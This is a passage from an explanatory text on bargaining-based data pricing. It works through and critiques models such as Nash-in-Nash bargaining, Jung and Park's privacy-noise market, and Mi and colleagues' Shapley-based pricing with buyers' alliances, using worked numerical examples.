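In the running example, the lift company's reserve price of 300 includes 140 for business it expects to lose to the buyer. *Data as Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) derives such a loss from a model of competition. Several players each pay 1 to bet on which of two outcomes will occur, and those who guess correctly share the pot. One player has a longer record of past outcomes than the others and can sell part of it to a competitor. The seller's lowest acceptable price, c, is the amount by which the sale reduces its expected winnings, and the buyer's highest, v, is the amount by which the sale raises the buyer's expected winnings. Neither includes the cost of collecting or copying data.

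A simplified version has three players, one of whom knows the outcome for certain while the others guess at random. The informed player expects to win 0.75. If it shares what it knows with one competitor, both expect to win 0.25, so the seller's reserve price is 0.5. The buyer would otherwise expect to lose 0.375, so the information is worth 0.625 to it. With ten players, the reserve price falls to 0.22 and the information's worth to the buyer rises to 0.89, because the two informed players now win mostly from the other eight. Casaburi and colleagues likewise find that some trades that are impossible in small markets become worthwhile in larger ones.

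They also find cases in which the seller gains by giving data away, since the two informed players together take more from the others. The seller's reserve price is then negative. If a sale brought the lift company 50 in other business and cost it nothing, c would be −50, and a buyer with a value of 500 would pay 225 after an equal split instead of 250. The betting game differs greatly from most data markets, partly because the uninformed players don't suspect that anyone knows more than they do. Its pricing rule is easier to apply elsewhere. The seller compares its profit with and without a better-informed competitor and includes the difference in c.

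### A consultant in the talks

Many buyers need help to use data, and a consultant who helps them will want a share of the gain. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics* compares separate negotiations with three-way talks among the seller, buyer and consultant. Three-way talks let the buyer capture more of the value the consultant adds, but the consultant may get part of the value the data has on its own.

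For example, suppose all three parties have equal bargaining power, the fault records alone are worth 600 to the buyer, and a consultant's analysis would add another 600. In separate talks, the buyer first acquires the records and then splits the added 600 with the consultant, who gets 300. The seller and buyer foresee this and split the remaining 900, so each gets 450. In three-way talks where nobody gets anything without full agreement, each party gets 400. The buyer gets 50 less than in separate talks because the consultant, although it now keeps only a third of the value it adds instead of half, also takes a third of the records' own value. If the records alone were worth only 300 and the analysis added 900, the buyer would do better in three-way talks, getting 400 instead of 375.

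The study also finds that a seller may earn the most by bundling data with its own analysis, even if a consultant's analysis would be better. In the first case above, the seller earns 450 from the records alone. If its own analysis adds 400 and the buyer then does without the consultant, the bundle is worth 1,000 and earns the seller 500, because no third party takes a share. If its analysis adds only 200, the bundle earns 400, so the seller earns more by selling the records alone. This is consistent with the study's finding that sellers with analytics skills may still profit from selling data without analysis.

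### Many pairs bargaining at once

When several sellers negotiate with several buyers, each price may depend on all the others. Economists who estimate such prices usually simplify by assuming that each pair divides the gain from its own deal as if every other deal will go ahead on the expected terms. They call this *Nash-in-Nash* bargaining, because each pair uses Nash's solution and the collection of deals is a Nash equilibrium. The price of 250 for each of two licences relied on this assumption. A and the seller took B's licence as given, so they had 500 to divide.

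Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2019), in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining*, gave the shortcut a foundation in alternating offers by extending Rubinstein's model to many firms on each side. All the firms on one side make offers in one round, and all those on the other side do so in the next. If only one pair fails to agree, it continues alone, much like the two parties in Rubinstein's game. They proved that under certain conditions there is an equilibrium in which every pair agrees immediately, at prices that approach the shortcut's prices as rounds become very short. All equilibria without delay have these same limiting prices. Ruling out equilibria with delay takes stronger assumptions.

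When one data deal fails, the value of the others changes. If A's talks collapse, B becomes the only holder and its licence is worth 800, but under the shortcut B still pays 250. If the seller and B would instead renegotiate and settle on 400, the seller has a better fallback when it bargains with A. With two licences at a price p, agreement with A gains the seller 2p − 400 and gains A 500 − p. These are equal at p = 300, so the seller earns 600 instead of 500. If shared records are worth 350 to each buyer, the price is 250 and two licences earn 500. The seller would then prefer selling two licences to selling a single exclusive one at 400, which reverses the earlier ranking.

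Taking the shortcut also means assuming that the seller cannot commit to licensing only A. With A's licence taken as given, the seller and B always gain from a second licence, even when A loses more from it than B gains. To find out whether exclusivity would be more profitable, an analyst has to work out the exclusive and non-exclusive arrangements separately and compare them. If A could resell the data to B, the seller's deal with B would add almost nothing, leaving little for the two of them to divide.

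The shortcut works worst for datasets that are useful only in combination. Suppose a buyer needs fault records from three companies to build a model worth 500, and any two sets are useless without the third. Each seller's records add the full 500 once the buyer has the other two, so the shortcut gives each seller half of that, 250, and the buyer would pay 750 in total for a model worth 500. The conditions in Collard-Wexler and colleagues exclude such strong complements, so their theorem does not support these prices. The buyer would do better to make each purchase conditional on the other two.

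## Negotiating a price and a level of privacy noise together

When data describes people, the two sides can bargain over both the price and how much random noise to add before the buyer sees the data. More noise protects people's privacy better but makes the data less useful. Jung and Park (2019), in *Privacy Bargaining with Fairness*, designed a market that sets the noise and the price together, using Rubinstein's formula as part of the price rule. Zhang and colleagues credit them with bringing the formula into data pricing. In Jung and Park's simulation, the full scheme divided profits much more evenly, though not because of the formula.

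### What ε measures

*Differential privacy* limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. When ε (epsilon) is 0.1, this factor is 1.11, so the result reveals almost nothing about that person. When ε is 2, the factor is 7.4.

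Suppose a buyer asks people whether they have diabetes, and each person's device sends the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. The answer is true 52.5% of the time if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1 and 88% if ε is 2. A smaller ε therefore means more noise, more privacy and less accuracy. The buyer can still estimate how common diabetes is, because it knows how often the devices send the opposite answer. But if about half of the people have it, the buyer needs about 86 times as many answers at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 1 for the same precision.

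Privacy losses add up over repeated sales. If one answer has an ε of 0.5 and a second, independently randomised answer from the same data has an ε of 0.7, the two together have an ε of 1.2 (Biswas, Jung and Palamidessi, 2021, *An Incentive Mechanism for Trading Personal Data in Data Markets*).

There is no accepted way to choose ε. Jung and Park report that experts pick values between 0.01 and 2 more or less arbitrarily. Biswas and colleagues cite an analysis that put Apple's value at about 10, which allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000. Jung and Park propose putting a price on ε and letting the two sides negotiate both.

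### From registration to a unit price

Jung and Park call the seller the provider and the buyer the consumer. Providers are individuals, consumers are mostly companies or government bodies, and a market manager acts as intermediary.

1. Each provider registers the highest ε it will accept and the price it asks per unit of ε. Each consumer registers the lowest ε it can use, the price it bids per unit, the number of providers it needs and its budget.
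2. The manager matches the two sides by price. Consumers prefer providers who ask for less, and providers prefer consumers who bid more. A consumer that needs 15 providers enters the matching as 15 copies of itself.
3. For each pair, the manager computes a unit price for the consumer's lowest acceptable ε.
4. The manager then looks for an additional amount of ε, with its own price, using a formula that includes a fairness term.
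5. The provider adds the corresponding noise and sends the data, and the consumer pays.

The first step is hard for many people. Nget, Cao and Yoshikawa (2017), in *How to Balance Privacy and Money through Pricing Mechanism*, surveyed 486 people in the United States about selling personal data and found that more than half of those willing to sell did not know what to charge. A price per unit of ε is probably even harder to set. The provider's upper limit also applies to each sale, not to the running total. *X-NegoBox* (2026), a framework for exchanging energy data, instead checks each request against what remains of the owner's total ε and refuses it if no acceptable value fits.

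In step 3, the manager takes a weighted average of the two stated prices:

price = ω × ask + (1 − ω) × bid, where ω = (1 − δ_c) / (1 − δ_p × δ_c).

δ_p is the provider's discount factor and δ_c is the consumer's, so ω is the share of the surplus the provider would get in Rubinstein's model if it made the first offer.

The manager infers each party's patience from its ask or bid. It ranks the n providers by their asks, with rank 1 for the highest, and computes each provider's privacy sensitivity, θ = (n − rank + 1) / (n − 1). The provider's discount factor, δ_p, is θ / r, where r is a scaling constant. The manager ranks the consumers' bids in the same way to get each consumer's need for data, γ, and sets the consumer's discount factor, δ_c, to (1 − γ) / r. Suppose there are eleven providers and eleven consumers, and r is 1. The provider with the fourth-highest ask has a δ_p of 8 / 10 = 0.8.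 The consumer with the fifth-highest bid has a γ of 0.7 and therefore a δ_c of 0.3.

Jung and Park reason that a provider who asks a high price cares about privacy and won't give way easily, while a consumer who bids a high price needs the data and will give way more easily. But a price rank doesn't measure how much of its gain a party loses by waiting, which is what a discount factor should measure. If a hundred providers with higher prices joined the market, this provider's discount factor would fall even though its patience had not changed. The ranking also counts each stated price twice, once in the average and once in the weight. Finally, the formula fails for the highest-bidding consumer. With ten consumers, that bidder's γ is 10 / 9, which makes its discount factor negative.

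### The weights are the wrong way round

A larger problem is that the rule can give the stronger bargainer the smaller share of the surplus. This follows from a simple calculation that Jung and Park don't make. Suppose the provider asks 6 per unit of ε and the consumer bids 8, and these are their true limits. If the provider's discount factor is 0.8 and the consumer's is 0.3, ω is 0.7 / 0.76 = 0.921, and the rule gives a price of 0.921 × 6 + 0.079 × 8 = 6.16. The provider gets only 8% of the surplus of 2 per unit of ε. Rubinstein's formula would give it 92.1%, for a price of 6 + 0.921 × 2 = 7.84.

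The error is in the weights. To give the provider a share ω of the gap between ask and bid, the rule should multiply the bid by ω and the ask by 1 − ω. As published, it moves the price towards the stronger side's own ask or bid, which is the worst price that side would accept.

| Ask | Bid | Provider's discount factor | Price under the published rule | Rubinstein's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
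| 6 | 8 | 0.2 | 6.51 | 7.49 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.16 | 7.84 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.2 | 7.49 | No trade |
| 8 | 6 | 0.8 | 7.84 | No trade |

A more patient provider gets a lower price when the bid is above the ask, and a higher price only when the ask exceeds the bid, as in the last two rows. Jung and Park treat the two figures as limits, since they count a price below the ask as a loss to the provider and a price above the bid as a loss to the consumer. On that reading, at a price of 7.84 with an ask of 8 and a bid of 6, the provider loses 0.16 per unit and the consumer loses 1.84, so they should not trade. The rule would be easier to defend if the figures were opening positions in a haggle, where sellers normally start above buyers, because a compromise near the more patient side's position would then make sense.

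### Reports instead of offers

The manager in this market computes the price from what the two sides have reported, so neither side can make a counteroffer, and delay is not a factor. *PRIVATA* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2019) implements the scheme as a web application that shows both sides the computed price and cancels the transaction if either refuses it. In Jung and Park's version, the manager forces the trade at the consumer's minimum ε to keep the market going.

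The procedure is therefore closer to the sealed-bid midpoint rule than to Rubinstein's game. Under the midpoint rule, both sides usually misstate their limits. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied the general version, in which the price can be any weighted average of the bid and the ask, but a trade happens only if the bid exceeds the ask. According to *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, each side's offer depends on its guess about the other's limit.

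In the example, a provider whose true limit is 6 can ask for 7.5. If the discount factors stay the same, this raises the price from 6.16 to 7.54 and the provider's gain per unit from 0.16 to 1.54. The main restraint is the matching step, where a provider who asks for too much may find no consumer. Even with corrected weights, the parties would have reason to misreport, especially the consumer, whose bid would then have a weight of 0.921.

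Jung and Park use a ledger to keep reports honest. After each trade, the manager records the gap between the price and each side's stated price, multiplied by the amount of ε sold. Accumulated losses count as credit. In the next negotiation, the manager divides a provider's credit by the largest credit of any provider and adds the result to that provider's discount factor. It does the same for consumers. A provider who has lost money therefore starts the next negotiation in a stronger position. Jung and Park expect gains and losses to cancel out over many trades.

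The ledger has the same problem as the weights. It compensates a provider for past losses by raising its discount factor, but this lowers the price when the bid is above the ask. Suppose a provider with a discount factor of 0.5 asks 6, and a consumer with a discount factor of 0.3 bids 8. The price is 6.35. If past losses raise the provider's factor to 0.8, the price falls to 6.16. When the bid is below the ask, the credit moves the price closer to the ask, which reduces future losses but doesn't recover past ones. The provider with the largest credit has 1 added to its discount factor, which puts the factor above 1, outside the range the formula allows. If the factor becomes 1.2, the price in this example is 5.81, below the provider's own ask.

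The ledger also gives providers no incentive to be honest, because the manager measures losses from the stated price. A provider whose true limit is 6 might ask for 9 and sell at 8. It gains 2 per unit, but the ledger records a loss of 1, which strengthens the provider's position next time.

Biswas and colleagues, including Jung, later replaced the negotiation with a payment rule under which, they proved, the provider does best by reporting its true price. The consumer announces how much ε it will buy at each price. It pays the provider's reported price for that amount, plus a bonus equal to the area under its demand curve above the reported price. Suppose the consumer buys 1 − p units at a reported price of p, and the provider's true price is 0.4. Without the bonus, the provider would do best to report 0.7, sell 0.3 units and gain 0.09. With the bonus, an honest provider sells 0.6 units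 for 0.24, which just covers its true price, and gains the bonus of 0.18. If it reports 0.6 or 0.2, it gains only 0.16. The consumer pays the honest provider 0.42 in total for units that the provider would have sold for 0.24.

In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) use an auction for federated learning, in which people train a shared model on their own devices and send only the updates. They train neural networks to set how much ε to buy from each person and what to pay, penalising rules that let a person gain by misreporting. Like Jung and Park, they assume a person's privacy cost is proportional to ε.

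### The fairness step and the simulation

The additional ε in step 4 is meant to keep providers in the market. Jung and Park expect the first price to favour consumers, because there are many more providers to choose from, and they worry that providers will leave. The manager therefore searches for an extra amount of ε and a price for it that maximise a weighted sum of the consumer's profit and a fairness term, within the consumer's budget. This price must exceed the provider's ask, so the provider gains on every extra unit.

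The fairness term multiplies one number for each of the consumer's providers: the provider's credit minus its gain from the extra ε, plus a constant that keeps the result positive. Suppose two providers have numbers of 10 and 6 before the extra sale, and one of them is to gain 4. The product is 6 × 6 = 36 if the first provider gains it and 10 × 2 = 20 if the second does, so the term favors giving it to the provider with the larger uncompensated loss. But the product would be 60 without any extra payment, so the term provides no incentive to pay providers more in total. That incentive has to come from the consumer's interest in more accurate data and from the requirement to pay above the ask.

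Jung and Park simulated a market with 10 consumers and 400 providers. Each consumer wanted 10 to 20 providers, and stated prices ranged from 1 to 10 per unit of ε. The table shows total profits after 100 transactions. The last row shows results for Nget and colleagues' *balanced pricing*, in which owners choose a maximum privacy loss and one of several payment schedules instead of naming a price.

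| Scheme | Worst-off provider | Median provider | Median consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation alone | −6,530.2 | 160.5 | 76,070.8 |
| With the credit ledger | −6,457.2 | 222.1 | 82,066.5 |
| With the fairness step | −809.0 | 2,028.3 | 26,451.4 |
| Balanced pricing | −6,206.4 | 2,378.2 | 84,468.8 |

The fairness step did the equalising. Negotiation alone left the median consumer with 474 times the profit of the median provider, and the fairness step reduced this to 13 times. The ledger added 62 to the median provider's profit and about 6,000 to the median consumer's, so the gap between them widened. (Jung and Park write that the ledger narrowed the gap, which fits the highest profits on each side but not the medians.)

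Profit per head is a questionable measure of fairness because there were 40 providers for every consumer. Forty times the median provider's profit is about 6,400 with negotiation alone and 81,000 with the fairness step. If the medians roughly reflect the averages, the providers as a group ended up with about three times as much as the consumers. The typical provider earned slightly more under balanced pricing than with the fairness step, but the fairness step clearly improved the position of the worst-off providers.

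In a separate test with 20 consumers and 1,200 providers, 170 providers had lost money after 100 transactions under the full scheme, compared with 923 under balanced pricing. A loss here means receiving less than one's stated price, which probably favours Jung and Park's scheme because balanced pricing was not designed around stated prices. The simulated participants could not misreport, so neither test shows whether the ledger deters misreporting.

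In the main simulations, each consumer had enough money to buy the largest possible ε from all its providers at the highest price. When Jung and Park cut the budgets in stages to 40% of that amount, more providers lost money, because the consumers had less to spend on extra ε.

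## Pricing datasets among several sellers and a buyers' alliance

A company that wants to train a model may need data from several sources, and other companies may want the same data. *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (Mi, Han and Chen, 2025) adapts Rubinstein's model to this situation. A platform groups the buyers into an alliance, which bargains with each seller separately over one price for that seller's dataset. The scheme divides the alliance's money among the sellers sensibly, but it assumes that buyers who like a dataset are extremely impatient, and its formula can give a price above their whole budget. The worked examples and checks of the algebra below are not in the paper.

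### What each dataset adds for each buyer

The platform first measures how useful each dataset is to each buyer. It trains the type of model the buyer wants on every combination of the sellers' datasets and evaluates each trained model on a test set that fits the buyer's needs. It then computes each dataset's *Shapley value*, which is its average added contribution over all orders in which the datasets could be combined.

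Suppose a buyer wants to predict lift breakdowns. Company A's records alone raise the share of faults that the buyer's model catches by 10 percentage points, company B's alone raise it by 6, and both together raise it by 12. A's records add 10 points if they come first and 6 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 8. B's records add 6 or 2, so theirs is 4. Scaling these values to add up to one gives utilities (ξ) of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B.

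Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed this measure for training data. They required that data that never changes a model's performance be worth nothing, that data with equal effects have equal value, and that values add up when a performance score is the sum of several others. Only the Shapley value meets all three, up to a constant factor. They stress that it depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other data available. This suits a negotiation, since the same records can be worth a lot to one buyer and little to another.

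The measure also captures a *category monopoly*, in which one seller holds all the data of a certain kind, so Mi and colleagues don't need a separate term for it. The monopolist's Shapley value is high when a buyer's model has to recognise that category, because adding the monopolist's data improves the model a great deal. The monopoly is worth nothing to a buyer who doesn't need the category.

The number of combinations doubles with every additional seller. Four sellers form 16, which is manageable, but twenty form about a million. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which sellers' data can be added.

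### How the utility scores can go wrong

Sellers can raise their Shapley values by copying their own data. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers have identical data, so each gets half of the value. If one of them enters a second copy, that seller holds two of the three identical datasets and gets two thirds. In Mi and colleagues' scheme, this would raise the seller's share of a budget of 900 from 450 to 600. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) describes alternatives to the Shapley value that remove the incentive to copy. They generally put more weight on what a dataset adds to medium-sized and large combinations, where a copy adds little.

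Payouts also depend on the choice of performance measure. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, valued individual records under different but equally defensible rules. In a credit dataset, changing only the treatment of very small combinations of records could shift the typical record's payout by about five times the average payout. They also show that a biased valuer can, with little computation, search for the rule that most favours a chosen group. Payouts for whole datasets from four sellers are probably less sensitive to how small combinations are treated, but a platform that picks the test set and the measure could still favour one seller.

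Errors in the test set have a more systematic effect. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added noise to test data and found that the Shapley values of training records shrank towards zero and fewer stayed positive. If every seller's value shrank by the same fraction, scaling the values to add up to one would restore each seller's original share. But a seller whose value fell to zero would lose its whole share of the budget.

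A dataset's value can also be negative. When Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres, one centre's data made predictions of colon cancer noticeably worse. Mi and colleagues give rules only for positive and zero utility, so it is unclear how their scheme would treat such a seller.

### Quality scores and the satisfaction index

The platform also scores each dataset for accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. Each score is 1.2, 1, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, from excellent to unsatisfactory. A dataset gets 1 for timeliness, for example, if at least 80% of it is still valid. The buyer's *satisfaction index* combines these scores with the utility:

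I = 0.42 × ξ + 0.27 × accuracy + 0.10 × completeness + 0.16 × consistency + 0.05 × timeliness.

I is zero if the dataset has no utility for the buyer, whatever its quality. If company A's records score 1 for accuracy, 0.6 for completeness, 1 for consistency and 0.4 for timeliness, I is 0.28 + 0.27 + 0.06 + 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.79.

Mi and colleagues derive the weights from judgements about which of two factors matters more, which they assume a survey of buyers would produce. They then test whether the judgements are consistent. The test means little, because their method gives each factor a single total and computes every comparison from those totals, which guarantees consistency. Two of the printed comparisons don't follow the stated rule. Correcting them would raise the weight on utility from 0.42 to 0.45, which is too small a change to matter much.

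Quality also changes the seller's reserve price. The seller reports a figure that covers its costs and a minimum profit, and the platform multiplies it by a weighted average of four quality scores, with weights of 0.55, 0.13, 0.26 and 0.06. Company A's average is 0.912, so a reported 300 becomes 273.60. If all four scores were 0.2, the 300 would become 60. But poor quality does not reduce the cost of removing customers' names or paying lawyers. If the sale costs the seller 300, the seller could end up selling at a loss. The reported figure also includes the cost of collecting the data, which is usually sunk by the time of the sale.

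### Pooling the buyers' budgets

Each buyer's budget is divided among the sellers in proportion to their utility for that buyer. The alliance's limit for a seller is the sum of that seller's shares across all buyers, and it replaces v in the price formula.

Suppose the buyer in the example has a budget of 900, so 600 goes to A and 300 to B. A second buyer has 600 and can use only A's records, so its whole budget goes to A. The alliance can pay up to 1,200 for A's data and 300 for B's.

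Joint purchase is one of the scheme's contributions. If four companies can each afford only 100, none of them can buy a dataset with a reserve price of 300, but together they can, and since data is non-rival they can all use it. Dividing budgets by Shapley value also keeps the alliance from paying more than the datasets are worth when they are useful only in combination. In the earlier example, three sets of fault records were worth 500 together and nothing apart, and bargaining pair by pair led to a total price of 750. Here each seller has the same Shapley value, so the alliance will pay each at most 166.67, or 500 in total.

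The rule has weaknesses too. It treats a buyer's budget as the data's value to that buyer, so the second buyer assigns all 600 to A even if the records are worth only 200 to it. The division is also rigid, so if B's reserve price were 350, there would be no sale, even if the alliance had money left over after paying A. Members also have reason to understate their budgets. If one of the four companies reported 50 instead of 100, the alliance could still afford the dataset, and that company would probably pay less for the same data. Mi and colleagues don't say how the members divide the price, and they assume the reported budgets are true.

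### Why a satisfied buyer becomes impatient

The central change to Rubinstein's model is the buyer's discount factor, which Mi and colleagues compute from the satisfaction index:

δ_b = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−kI)).

The simulation picks the constant k at random from 7, 10, 15 and 20. The discount factor is highest, at 0.5, when I is zero and falls quickly as I rises. The table shows the effect on a seller that makes the first offer, has a discount factor of 0.9 and a reserve price of 300, and faces a buyer with a value of 800. It uses Rubinstein's original formula, with full knowledge on both sides.

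| Satisfaction index | δ_b if k = 7 | δ_b if k = 20 | Seller's share if k = 7 | Price if k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 90.9% | 754.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.148 | 0.007 | 98.3% | 791.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.029 | 0.00005 | 99.7% | 798.49 |
| 0.79 | 0.004 | almost 0 | 99.96% | 799.80 |

An index of 0.5 is typical of the simulation, where the average quality score of 0.68 contributes 0.39 and a quarter of the total utility contributes 0.11. A buyer with this index has a discount factor of about 0.03 even with the lowest k, so it would lose 97% of its gain by waiting one round. That might be realistic for a buyer of market data that will be useless tomorrow, but not for a company that simply likes a dataset. The running example used a factor of 0.8, which gave a price of 657.14.

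Because the buyer's discount factor, δ_b, is so low, the first offer is close to an ultimatum. If the seller opens, the seller's patience hardly affects the price, because even a seller with a discount factor of zero would get 97% of the surplus. The price depends much more on who opens. If the seller's discount factor is 0.5 and δ_b is 0.029, the price is 792.57 when the seller opens and 546.28 when the buyer does.

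Mi and colleagues use a buyer's satisfaction to set δ_b, reasoning that a satisfied buyer is eager to obtain the data. That eagerness should already be part of v, so this counts it twice. A better version of the scheme would use satisfaction only to estimate v.

The alliance's discount factor is the average of its members' factors, weighted by their total budgets. The average includes members who have no use for the dataset, and their factor of 0.5 makes them the most patient negotiators in the alliance. For example, if k = 7 and the alliance has four members with equal budgets, three with an index of 0.5 and one with no use for the data, the average is 0.147, most of which comes from the member with no use for the data.

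The platform's disclosure of information then raises the buyers' factor by a percentage η, up to 100%. Doubling the factor from 0.029 lowers the price only slightly, from 798.49 to 796.91.

Mi and colleagues also contradict themselves about how a buyer's satisfaction affects the discount factor. When they explain the curve, they correctly say that a more satisfied buyer has a lower discount factor. When they discuss their results, they say twice that the buyer's discount factor rises with satisfaction, and that the price rises with that factor. Both claims are backwards, but the errors cancel out, so their conclusion that satisfaction raises the price still follows from the formula.

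Improving a dataset's quality therefore affects its price in several ways. It raises the seller's reserve price and, through the four scores, the satisfaction index. It usually also improves the buyer's model's performance, which raises the index again and increases the dataset's Shapley value and so its share of the budget. These effects would be hard to separate in a test of how much buyers pay for accuracy.

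### The three-stage solution

Three-stage bargaining models already existed in data pricing. Xia, Zhang and Lu, in *Data Asset Pricing Model for Power Grid Corporations*, mention two, including one for electric power data. Mi and colleagues use three stages to solve a game without a last round. The seller proposes a price, the alliance makes a counteroffer and the seller proposes again. Because the seller is in the same position in the first and third stages, Mi and colleagues set those two prices equal.

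They add uncertainty about the seller's pricing. The alliance expects the seller to charge either a high price or the lowest price it usually accepts, which exceeds its reserve price by a margin α. The alliance gives the high price a probability of p_1 in the first stage and p_2 in the second. With c = 300 and α = 0.5, the low price is 450. When the seller asks for P, the alliance's expected gain from accepting is

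p_1 × (v − P) + (1 − p_1) × (v − (1 + α) × c).

The calculation then works backwards, as in the games with a last round. The alliance's counteroffer is c + δ_s × (P − c), and the seller's opening price leaves the alliance indifferent between accepting it and making that counteroffer. With the terms regrouped, the published result is

P = c + [(1 − δ_b) × (v − c) − α × c × (1 − p_1 − δ_b × (1 − p_2))] / (p_1 − δ_s × δ_b).

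If both probabilities are 1, this formula reduces to Rubinstein's price, as it should. With other probabilities, the denominator is wrong. Mi and colleagues weight the alliance's second-stage counteroffer by the probability p_2 when they first write out the alliance's expected gain, but they drop this factor in the next step. The denominator should be p_1 − p_2 × δ_s × δ_b.

The table compares the formulas for c = 300, v = 800, α = 0.5, δ_s = 0.9, p_1 = 0.9 and p_2 = 0.45.

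| Buyer's discount factor | Rubinstein's price | Published formula | With p_2 restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800.00 | 838.89 | 838.89 |
| 0.03 | 798.46 | 841.21 | 832.16 |
| 0.2 | 787.80 | 857.64 | 790.23 |
| 0.4 | 768.75 | 888.89 | 730.89 |

With these numbers, the published formula makes the buyers pay more as they become more patient, which is the opposite of Rubinstein's result. Restoring p_2 corrects this.

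The simulation may have used the correct formula. Mi and colleagues report that the seller's profit rose with p_2, which makes sense because an alliance that expects a high price later will pay more now. In the published formula, a higher p_2 always lowers the price. If δ_b is 0.4 and p_2 rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the price falls from 917 to 850 under the published formula but rises from 702 to 785 under the corrected one.

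### A price above the buyer's value

Even with the algebra corrected, the price in the first row is 838.89, about 39 more than the data is worth to the buyers. They accept it because of how their expected gain is defined. It includes a 0.9 probability of paying 838.89, and so losing 38.89, and a 0.1 probability of paying 450, and so gaining 350. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and gain cancel, so accepting seems no worse than refusing. But the seller has already asked for 838.89, and nobody has offered the data for 450.

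A buyer knows what a seller has just asked for, though it may be unsure what the seller will ask for later. Accepting P is worth v − P, and if the seller accepts the buyer's counteroffer, the buyer pays what it offered. Writing both gains this way eliminates p_1 and p_2 and gives Rubinstein's formula again. Uncertainty about the seller should affect only what the buyers expect to happen after a refusal, as it does in the models of hidden information.

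The alliance also has to know more than the paper says it does. Its counteroffer depends on c and δ_s, although it supposedly doesn't know the seller's reserve price. But it knows the margin α and the seller's lowest acceptable price, so it could work out c by dividing 450 by 1.5.

### The simulation

Mi and colleagues tested the scheme on ten categories of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 online discussion posts on topics such as politics, sport and space. There were four sellers, with reserve prices between 200 and 400, and four buyers, with budgets between 600 and 1,000. They used three ownership patterns:

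- Seller 1 held one category alone and 30% of all the data, and the others held 30%, 20% and 20%.
- Seller 1 held only its exclusive category, and the others divided the rest 4:3:3.
- All four sellers held equal amounts of every category.

They combined each with two demand patterns. Under mixed demand, one buyer needed only seller 1's special category, one needed everything, one needed everything except that category, and one needed three categories including it. Under uniform demand, all four buyers needed everything. The table shows each seller's gain over its reserve price.

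| Ownership | Demand | Seller 1's gain | Average gain of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive category and other data | Mixed | 1,131.50 | 59.05 |
| Exclusive category and other data | Uniform | 583.93 | 406.17 |
| Exclusive category only | Mixed | 295.86 | 209.68 |
| Exclusive category only | Uniform | 25.12 | 369.33 |
| Equal shares | Mixed | 218.04 | 393.91 |
| Equal shares | Uniform | 332.99 | 356.56 |

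Seller 1 had a monopoly in both its best and its worst case. In the best case, one buyer needed only the exclusive category, so its entire budget of 773 went to seller 1. Seller 1 also had plenty of other data that the remaining buyers wanted. In the worst case, seller 1 had one category out of ten, and every buyer needed all ten. A tenth of the alliance's total budget was 298, less than seller 1's reserve price of 343, but seller 1's data sold for 368.

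A monopoly is therefore worth little in this scheme unless some buyer depends on it. With the ownership pattern, reserve prices and budgets held fixed, changing from uniform to mixed demand raised seller 1's gain by 548 in one case and 271 in the other. Comparisons between ownership patterns are less reliable because Mi and colleagues drew new reserve prices and budgets for each. Chance clearly matters, since the four sellers' gains ranged from 218 to 521 under mixed demand even when they held equal shares.

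Mi and colleagues say their method keeps monopolists from setting unreasonable prices that would disrupt a sale. The sales did go through in the simulation, but the buyer that depended on the monopoly paid 743 of its budget of 773, or 96%. They also advise a seller in the worst-case position to raise its reserve price or offer more categories. Offering more categories would attract more of the budget, but raising the reserve price would probably just end the sale, since the buyers had assigned so little money to that seller.

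The reported prices are hard to reconcile with the stated settings. With equal shares and uniform demand, the buyers' budgets exceeded the sellers' reserve prices by 2,053, and the buyers kept 650 (32%). With a typical satisfaction index, the formula would have left them almost nothing. The random draws may have produced unusually low satisfaction, or the program may have differed from the printed formulas. Mi and colleagues don't compare their prices with those of any other method, so the simulation shows how the scheme responds to ownership and demand but not whether its prices are better.

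### Whether an alliance bargains better

The buyers' alliance gains no bargaining power from its size, although companies often buy together to get a lower price. Its discount factor is an average of its members' factors, and the formula doesn't include the number of buyers who would leave the negotiation together.

Chae and Heidhues (2003), in *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power*, use alternating offers with a risk of breakdown to show how an alliance could help buyers. In their model, two buyers need inputs from two separate suppliers. One buyer negotiates for both, and they split the gains equally. Each buyer then risks half of each deal instead of all of one, and a successful deal with one supplier makes failure with the other less frightening. Many kinds of risk-averse buyers therefore bargain more boldly as an alliance and get a larger share, while risk-neutral buyers gain no advantage.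 Small companies that buy training data may well be risk-averse, so they could benefit from an alliance in this way.

In *Buyer Alliances in Vertically Related Markets*, Molina (2024) used household purchases of bottled water to study three alliances that French food retailers formed in 2014. He estimates that the alliances raised the retailers' share of the industry's profit from 65% to 87%. In his model, the alliances gain power partly because all members can stop selling a brand if talks with its manufacturer fail, which leaves the manufacturer with fewer other outlets. The same threat would matter for data, because a seller could lose every member of an alliance as a customer if talks failed, rather than the one customer it would lose if it licensed to each company separately.

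An alliance does not necessarily help all its members. In some of Molina's simulations, the largest retailer in each alliance did worse than it would have alone, partly because its smaller rival got the same purchase price and became a stronger competitor. A large company that buys fault records together with a smaller competitor faces the same risk, since both will have the data.

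## Paying for features and trained models by measured performance

The buyers' alliance pays a fixed price for each dataset, even if the data later improves its members' models less than expected. A buyer can avoid this risk by paying according to the improvement it measures. In *A Bargaining-based Approach for Feature Trading in Vertical Federated Learning*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a negotiation that uses such a payment. It applies to a form of joint training in which the seller never hands over its data.

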